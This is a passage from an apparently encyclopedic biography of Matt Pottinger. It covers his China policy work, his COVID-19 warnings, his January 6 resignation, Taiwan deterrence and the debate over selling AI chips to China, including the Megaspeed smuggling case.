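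Pottinger told Davis that the rule was "extremely effective" and that it led Britain to ban the company. The British case supports him. In July 2020 ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by 2027, saying the American rule had made Huawei's future supplies too uncertain to trust. He was less careful when he said the ban spread from there, naming Australia as the earliest case and Japan as the next, because both had acted against Huawei in 2018, well before the chip rule existed. Australia based its decision on its own security assessment, and its officials had done much to alarm the Americans about Huawei.

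Huawei's sales fell by more than a quarter in 2021 but later recovered, and in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. Pottinger complained that Huawei had evaded the controls by setting up a company under another name and that the Commerce Department had failed to follow up. Critics of the controls argued that cutting off a determined buyer gives it a strong reason to build its own suppliers. Both explanations could be true, and the same dispute recurred over AI chips.

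### Who drove the shift

McMaster said that Pottinger "conceptualized and drove" the biggest change in American foreign policy since the Cold War ended. The quotation appears on the website of the Marathon Initiative, a think tank Pottinger advises, so the setting is promotional, but McMaster had worked with him and could judge.

In September 2020, though, McMaster credited Trump in almost the same words. In an interview reported in *McMaster praises Trump's policy toward China* (Chamberlain, 2020), he called the new policy the most significant shift since the Cold War and said of Trump, "He got it right." Both statements can be true if Trump wanted a confrontation and Pottinger supplied the plan. Pottinger's own account is close to this. He said he wrote his transition paper after hearing Trump call existing policy a failure, and thought the president-elect's attitude might fit some of his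 ideas.

Other officials can also claim credit for the shift in China policy. Nadia Schadlow, another member of McMaster's staff, led the drafting of the 2017 National Security Strategy. Robert Lighthizer, the trade representative, built the legal case for the tariffs. Many people in Asia saw the shift as official only in October 2018, when Vice President Mike Pence gave a speech on China at the Hudson Institute. Cary Huang, a columnist for the South China Morning Post, compared the speech to Churchill's "iron curtain" speech and saw it as the result of two years of tense exchanges and failed talks.

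Opinion on China was also changing outside the White House. According to an essay in the H-Diplo/ISSF policy series, a bipartisan group of experts, many of them advisers to Hillary Clinton's campaign, still saw "no reason for a fundamental adjustment" in China policy in 2016. Within a few years much of Washington had adopted the language of competition. Xi did a lot to bring this about. He removed the limit on his time in office in 2018, and the camps in Xinjiang became widely known that year. Pottinger himself called Xi and the party "the real protagonist" of the split in technology. The Democrats kept the approach when they returned to office, which they probably would not have done if it had been one adviser's project. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Biden's officials as building on earlier export controls and making them more systematic.

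Trump's second term is a rough test of how much his first-term advisers mattered, since Pottinger and most of his colleagues were gone. The New York Times reported in 2026 that Trump, back from meetings in China, was describing the two countries as a "G2" of equal superpowers, and it called the policy a sharp departure from his first term. This suggests that the 2017 strategy owed more to the people around Trump than McMaster acknowledged when he praised the president. The comparison is imperfect because China's retaliation in the 2025 trade war had also made confrontation more damaging. American policy would probably have hardened in some form by 2020 anyway. Pottinger's most distinctive contribution was having a plan written before the administration began and staying long enough to see much of it through.

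### The pandemic

Pottinger, who had covered SARS as a reporter, began asking contacts in China about the new coronavirus in January 2020. On January 28 he told Trump in the Oval Office that some people in China were testing positive without symptoms. According to Bob Woodward's book *Rage* (2020), Pottinger compared the outbreak to the influenza pandemic of 1918 and warned against thinking of it as another SARS.

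The difference was important because people with SARS had been most infectious once they were visibly ill, so hospitals could stop the disease by isolating the sick. That would not stop a virus that spread from people who felt well. Two days after the meeting, a report in The New England Journal of Medicine seemed to confirm Pottinger's warning. It described Germans infected by a visitor from Shanghai who had seemed healthy, but the visitor had in fact felt mildly ill. Pottinger's warning was still correct, though the evidence was thin when he gave it. In January 2021, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated with a model that people without symptoms, most of whom would later fall ill, caused more than half of all transmission.

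He also called for limits on travel from China. Other officials worried about the economic cost, but by the end of the month the government's senior health officials supported restrictions. On January 31 Trump barred most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous two weeks, though American citizens and permanent residents could still come home.

The benefit of the restrictions on travel from China is harder to establish. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in Science in March 2020 that even a 90 percent cut in travel to and from mainland China would only modestly slow the epidemic unless countries also reduced transmission at home. The United States did little to reduce transmission in February, when a faulty test left officials unable to tell how far the virus had spread. Genetic studies later traced most of New York's first wave to Europe, which Trump did not restrict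 until mid-March. The limits on China may have given the government some time to prepare, but it largely wasted that time.

In February 2021, a month after leaving office, Pottinger told CBS that the circumstantial evidence that the virus emerged through some kind of human error, such as a laboratory accident, far outweighed the evidence for a natural outbreak. The question remains open. The FBI, the Energy Department and, since January 2025, the CIA have leaned toward a laboratory-related origin, the last two with low confidence, while other US agencies have leaned toward natural exposure. Several studies in scientific journals found that the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals. China has withheld early patient records and laboratory data that might help settle the question. Pottinger's view is respectable, but "far outweighed" was stronger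 than the public evidence justified, then or now.

### The May Fourth speech

On May 4, 2020, the anniversary of the May Fourth Movement, Pottinger spoke in Mandarin from the White House to an online conference held by the University of Virginia's Miller Center. In a passage reprinted in *Documents on Democracy* (2020), he said that students gathered on Tiananmen Square in 1919 because Western powers at the Paris peace conference had let Japan keep Chinese territory that Germany had occupied. He presented the movement as a demand for self-government and praised the scholar Hu Shih, who had campaigned for writing in the language ordinary people spoke.

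Pottinger then honored two doctors who had raised the alarm about the coronavirus and suffered for it. When governments crush small acts of courage, he said, "big acts of bravery follow" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2020). He also connected the Chinese movement with the populism that had elected Trump.

The novelist Murong Xuecun told Radio Free Asia that the speech would "inspire many people" when Western countries seemed to have lost interest in Chinese democracy (Tang and Eckert, 2020). Few people in China could watch it easily. Language Log's *A Chinese citizen's thoughts on Matt Pottinger's speech in Mandarin* describes official efforts to block the speech and quotes a viewer who got around them. The viewer thought Pottinger's Chinese was excellent, except that he stressed so many words that he sounded slightly machine-generated.

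In *Matt Pottinger's remarks misread the May Fourth spirit*, Yuan (2020) accused him of misunderstanding the movement. Yuan Sha worked for a research institute under China's foreign ministry and was writing for state television, so the complaint was predictable, but it has a basis in history. May Fourth was a nationalist movement as well as a democratic one. Chen Duxiu, one of its leading figures, helped found the Communist Party two years later, and the party has claimed the movement as part of its own history ever since. Pottinger treated the liberal strand as the whole. Geremie Barmé, an Australian historian who has often criticized the party, also criticized the speech in a long commentary, *Mangling May Fourth 2020 in Washington*. The link to Trump was probably the weakest part of the speech, since Hu Shih was a professor who believed in education and gradual reform, but the appeal to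 Chinese citizens to claim a democratic tradition of their own doesn't depend on that link.

### January 6, 2021

In July 2022, Pottinger testified about his last day at work to the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol. Montana Public Radio published the hearing transcript in *Here's every word from the 8th Jan. 6 committee on its investigation* (2022).

While Trump addressed his supporters near the White House, Pottinger was at a scheduled meeting with India's ambassador. He got back at about 2:30 p.m. and saw the first pictures of the violence on television. An aide handed him a printed copy of a tweet Trump had posted at 2:24, saying that Pence had lacked the courage to do what should have been done. Pottinger's staff had long printed out the president's tweets for him, after foreign diplomats brought up ones he hadn't seen. Pence was at the Capitol presiding over the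 count of electoral votes, and rioters were already inside. Pottinger said the tweet "looked like fuel being poured on the fire" and that he decided at that moment to resign.

According to PBS's *Who is Matthew Pottinger and why is he testifying* (2022), before resigning he tried to persuade Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, that Trump needed to calm the crowd. At 4:17 p.m. Trump released a video in which he told the rioters to go home and said he loved them. At about 4:30 p.m. Pottinger reached O'Brien, who was traveling, and resigned. O'Brien accepted but asked him to stay until he got back. Pottinger agreed because he was the most senior national security official in the building and feared that a foreign government or terrorist group might take advantage of his absence. He stayed at his desk overnight, briefed O'Brien on the morning of January 7 and left.

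O'Brien's account agrees with Pottinger's. In the House January 6th Committee's *Interview of Robert O'Brien* (2022), which was not under oath, O'Brien said Pottinger had left "with my blessing" and recalled that three or four senior directors had resigned too. O'Brien stayed because Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, had urged him to and because he wanted to finish the handover to Biden's team. The White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, also considered resigning but feared that his replacement might give Trump bad advice. Their reasons for staying count somewhat against Pottinger's decision, since the remaining two weeks were risky. But he had waited until O'Brien was back and could run the staff.

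Pottinger told the committee that he was proud of the administration's foreign policy and that Trump had "every right" to challenge the election results in court. Once judges had heard the evidence and ruled, he said, a candidate who kept contesting the election was "actually challenging the Constitution itself". He also thought the riot had helped China, Russia and Iran argue that American democracy was failing.

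On January 20, as Biden took office, China's foreign ministry announced sanctions on 28 people whom it accused of violating Chinese sovereignty. The list included Pottinger, O'Brien, Bolton and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo. Biden's National Security Council called the move "unproductive and cynical". The sanctions barred the 28 and their immediate families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. They also restricted companies and institutions associated with them from doing business with China, so anyone who wanted to hire Pottinger would have to weigh the risk of losing business there.

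## After government: think tanks, Taiwan and the case against selling AI chips to China

In 2021 Pottinger became a distinguished visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University. He has also chaired the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies since at least May 2024. By 2024 he was also chief executive of Garnaut Global, which the University of California San Diego's China center describes as a research firm that uses public sources and serves asset managers and corporate clients. In 2025 he joined the board of RAND, the research organization whose intelligence study had criticized the military's work in Afghanistan.

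Garnaut's clients pay for research on China, so Pottinger has a commercial interest in a subject he advises Congress on. It isn't obvious how that interest might bias him. Investors need such research whether they are entering China or leaving it, and he held his main views long before he ran the firm. He gave his Garnaut title when he wrote for The New York Times in December 2025. The cover page of his congressional testimony a month later lists only FDD and Hoover.

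### Winning or managing the competition

In April 2024 Pottinger and Mike Gallagher, the congressman who had served alongside him in Iraq, published *No Substitute for Victory* in Foreign Affairs. They credited President Biden with tighter chip controls and stronger alliances, but rejected his stated aim of "managing competition" with China. They compared it to détente, the 1970s policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union, which they thought Moscow had used to build up its forces while Washington relaxed. They also thought Biden had gained little by sending five cabinet-level officials to China in the summer of 2023.

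They wanted Washington to define winning as the point at which China's leaders stopped trying to defeat the United States and its friends, in a hot or cold war, and the Chinese people looked for a way of governing themselves that did not rely on repression. To get there, the two proposed raising defense spending from about 3 percent of national income to 4 or 5 percent, and spending an extra $20 billion a year for five years on forces that could stop an invasion of Taiwan. They would also end China's normal trade status, extend the chip controls to quantum computing and biotechnology, and help Chinese citizens get around internet censorship. They accepted that these measures would cause friction, but said they did not mean "forcible regime change, subversion, or war."

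Foreign Affairs printed three responses that summer in Doshi, Weiss and colleagues' *What Does America Want From China?* (2024). Rush Doshi, who had just left Biden's NSC staff, agreed with much of Pottinger and Gallagher's assessment of Beijing and liked the $20 billion fund. But he thought they were betting on the Communist Party's collapse, and that a party that believed Washington wanted it gone would have "little reason to exercise restraint." He also noted that they had revived engagement's old goal of a more liberal China, hoping to achieve it through toughness after trade had failed. Doshi wanted US officials to meet often with their Chinese counterparts and explain each competitive step, so that Beijing did not assume the worst.

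Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, and James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, argued that outside pressure is as likely to strengthen an authoritarian government as to weaken it. Paul Heer, once the top US intelligence analyst for East Asia, thought the essay exaggerated Xi's ambitions. He suspected that one of its main pieces of evidence, a remark by Xi to Vladimir Putin about the two of them driving historic changes, had been mistranslated.

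Pottinger and Gallagher replied that they had checked the recording and that the Mandarin supported their reading. They answered Doshi by arguing that communist dictatorships become more aggressive as they grow more comfortable, so weakening the party would make it easier to deal with. They took this argument from Richard Pipes, a historian on Ronald Reagan's NSC staff. When the columnist Fareed Zakaria also accused them of wanting something like regime change, they pointed out in *The high cost of failing to contain China* (The Washington Post, 2024) that they had explicitly disavowed it.

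The disavowal applies more to their methods than to their goal, which they had described as a China "free from communist dictatorship". Xi is unlikely to find the distinction reassuring. The Soviet case is also thin support for Pipes's rule. *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, a ChinaTalk newsletter commentary on the exchange, notes that Reagan's approach brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in 1983, and that its success depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, whom Xi regards as a warning. Pottinger and Gallagher had the stronger argument about the results of diplomacy. Biden warned Xi in March 2022 not to give Russia material support for its war in Ukraine. Two years later his secretary of state called China "overwhelmingly the number one supplier" of Russia's war machine. Doshi listed restored military contacts and some action on fentanyl ingredients as gains, but these look modest by comparison.

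### Deterring an attack on Taiwan

*The Boiling Moat*, which Pottinger edited and Hoover published in July 2024, is about the war he most wants to prevent, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He told Jonathan Movroydis in a Hoover interview that he and the political scientist Larry Diamond thought of the book while visiting Taiwan in late 2022. The moat is the Taiwan Strait, which an invading army would have to cross under attack from missiles and drones. The contributors set out what Taiwan, the United States and Japan should each do to make that crossing look hopeless.

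Pottinger explained the reasoning at the book's launch in Taipei, according to Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based publication. He said that deterring a dictatorship really means deterring one person, by "eroding the dictator's sense of optimism" about war. The book estimates that more than ten thousand Americans could die in three weeks of fighting, and warns that if China seized Taiwan's chip industry, the economic damage could rival that of the Second World War.

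In its review, *The Boiling Moat* (2024), AmCham Taiwan, the American business chamber in Taipei, called the plan structured and actionable but complained that it left some logistical and political assumptions unchallenged. The New Yorker's reviewer wrote in *The Taiwan Tangle* that military strategists were hampered by a "simplistic, sloganeering sense of history." Pottinger's theory works best if Xi is waiting for good odds. A leader who thought he was about to lose Taiwan for good might fight despite bad odds, and more missiles would not ease that fear. Doshi's meetings might help, so the two approaches are less opposed than the Foreign Affairs exchange suggests.

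### The case against selling chips

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely to American designs, and since 2025 much of Pottinger's public work has been about who may buy them. On January 6, 2025, he and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in The Wall Street Journal (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They also argued that because gains in AI build on each other, whoever advanced most in the next four years would stay ahead for decades.

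They thought export controls were working, but warned that China was evading them by using shell companies, which hide their real owners, to set up data centers in countries that could still import American chips. They proposed tracking the chips and supplying such countries only if they promised not to help China's AI efforts and their data centers met verifiable security standards. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they are short of chips, just as Nvidia, the leading chip designer, gains from selling to them.

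In the summer of 2025 the new Trump administration instead allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip with reduced power, and Pottinger objected in an article that August. In December Trump said he would also allow the H200, about six times as powerful, in return for 25 percent of the sales. Pottinger and Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, responded in The New York Times with *Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy* (Buchanan and Pottinger, 2025). They wrote that national security "shouldn't ever have a price".

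The formal rule came out on January 13, 2026, and Pottinger testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee the next day. Pottinger (2026), in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, compared the sales to giving China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. He said the chips would help China's military with nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, drones and much else, and help subsidized Chinese companies take business from American ones. He then argued against three "myths" that he thought had misled the administration.

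Pottinger disputed the claim that China is only "nanoseconds" behind in AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had used the word in November 2025 to soften an earlier remark that China would win the AI race. Pottinger cited a leading scientist at Alibaba who, four days before the hearing, had put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20 percent at most, because of the shortage of computing power. He saw a sign of desperation in Beijing's recent decision to set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. He also quoted Chris McGuire, a former US official, who calculated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

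Pottinger thought Beijing would use Nvidia as a stopgap and then drop it. Supporters of the sales hoped that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia would become "addicted" to American technology and lose interest in domestic chips. Pottinger quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor association, who had said the week before that imports would not weaken China's determination to innovate independently and that their purpose was "to catch up better".

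Pottinger said the most dangerous of the three claims was that the race is already lost, which he called "defeatism masquerading as 'realism'". American companies still designed the best chips and dominated cloud computing.

He therefore recommended that Washington let China spend hundreds of billions of dollars trying to reinvent what America already had. He said Congress should reverse the H200 decision, write limits into law and close the loopholes that let China make, buy or rent computing power. He also wanted the Netherlands and Japan to hold their companies to the same limits that American companies face on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China.

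Jon Finer, Pottinger's Democratic successor in the White House, testified alongside him and largely agreed. Finer also wanted export controls kept out of trade negotiations with Beijing.

### The case for selling them

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, defended the decision at another House hearing the same day. According to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, he called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and said Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, the "crown jewel technologies", would stay off limits. Sales to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers, and Chinese companies could not put the chips in data centers abroad. When a congressman raised nuclear weapons design and military logistics, Kratsios replied that China already had chips that could do that work.

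Huang's case is about who supplies the world's AI developers. According to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, he and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, expected sales to bring in revenue for Nvidia and the US government and to keep Chinese companies building on American software. Sacks added that Huawei would have less reason to redouble its efforts to catch up if it faced competition from Nvidia in China. Huang also maintained that supplying China was compatible with protecting the United States. In June 2026, he told shareholders that Nvidia would put national security ahead of sales, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*.

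ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, also argued that the American ban had given Beijing what it wanted, because Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips even when they are worse. A Brookings commentary defended looser controls partly by arguing that AI progress had reached a plateau. The models released in 2026 have disproved that claim, but the arguments about Huawei and American software don't depend on it.

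### Whether sales slow China's chipmaking

Nobody has been able to test the "addiction" theory properly, because few H200s seem to have reached China legally. On the day Pottinger testified, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told shipping agents the chips were not allowed in. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later testified that no sales had been finalized. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, Nvidia received licenses for limited quantities but did not expect meaningful shipments soon, because of restrictions on both sides.

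Beijing's reluctance is strong evidence against Sacks's argument. Alibaba and ByteDance wanted the chips, but their government would not let them become dependent on an American supplier. Beijing's reluctance also means that the H200 decision has so far helped China's military much less than Pottinger feared.

His opponents are right that the controls gave China another reason to build its own industry, a point made in the CSIS analysis. But the subsidies he cited go back to 2014, four years before the first Trump administration restricted China's access to chipmaking equipment. China would have tried anyway, and the controls probably added urgency and money. Its industry was still not independent by 2025. That summer DeepSeek, a prominent Chinese AI company, reportedly tried and failed to train a new model on Chinese chips, as Buchanan and Pottinger pointed out.

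### The size of the gap

McGuire's figures compare the best American and Chinese chips, but the H200 is not America's best. The Carnegie Endowment put the H200 only about 30 percent ahead of Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese chip at the time, so Buchanan and Pottinger's claim that no Chinese chip was "close to matching" it seems overstated. But Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027, more than three years after Nvidia released it.

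The difference in quantity is much larger. Carnegie cited estimates that American companies would produce at least twenty times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones in 2025 and at least fifty times as much in 2026. Buchanan and Pottinger put Chinese output at 1 to 3 percent of the American total, and cited testimony by Trump's own officials that China would make only 200,000 AI chips a year. This is Pottinger's best evidence, because it counters the arguments of both Kratsios and Huang. A mediocre chip is valuable to a buyer who cannot get enough chips of any kind, and even a capped supply could add significantly to such a small output.

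MeriTalk reported that Finer gave the same range at the January hearing, though he compared China with all the democratic countries combined. Pottinger acknowledged in his testimony that China had brilliant engineers, plenty of data and many subsidized coal-fired power plants, but he called its shortage of advanced chips the "central bottleneck".

### How much it holds back Chinese models

Even Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, describes Chinese models as close in intelligence to American ones. If computing power decided everything, they should be far behind by now. DeepSeek did acknowledge in late 2025 that its newest model still lagged behind American models, and blamed a shortage of computing power. Huang's "nanoseconds" was an exaggeration, but it is closer to the truth for models than for chips.

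Anthropic attributes the small gap to Chinese talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The company has an obvious stake in that explanation, but there is independent support for the part about loopholes. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely from abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, Chinese production figures badly understate the computing power available to Chinese developers, and the small gap is weak evidence of how well they would do without those chips. The estimate also weakens Amodei and Pottinger's claim that the controls had been effective, because although the controls slowed China, Chinese developers got around them on a large scale.

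### Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule

The best-known leak was Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore with close ties to China. According to Grunewald, it bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The rentals were legal, but US officials suspect that Megaspeed also sent some of the chips into China illegally.

McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, lists the warning signs about Megaspeed. In October 2023 Washington barred AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a new Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days later Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. However, *Megaspeed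 imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that the company kept importing the chips, evidently through other suppliers.

Huang resigned in November 2026 over personal conduct that included an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He was Nvidia's chief executive again by December 3, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee; *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) identifies him by that title. He had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but he told the senators that he probably became aware around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China that way. His defense, according to Gioino (2026) in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, is that Nvidia did not know at the time. Neither Huang nor anyone else has said how many chips were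 involved, which McGuire considers the most important question.

Megaspeed closely resembles the arrangement Amodei and Pottinger described in January 2025. The government did not act on it until 22 months later, when the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil on November 16, 2026. The department also restricted exports to data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, as *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reported. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the proper restrictions were now in place, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

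McGuire wants tighter export controls. Chinese companies' subsidiaries in the United States can still buy the chips without a license, and one of these subsidiaries was a main supplier to Megaspeed. He expects Congress to pass several measures by the end of the year. One would ban the export to China of an important class of Dutch chipmaking machines, much as Pottinger had recommended in January. Another would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months but, according to McGuire, would still let the administration license the H200.
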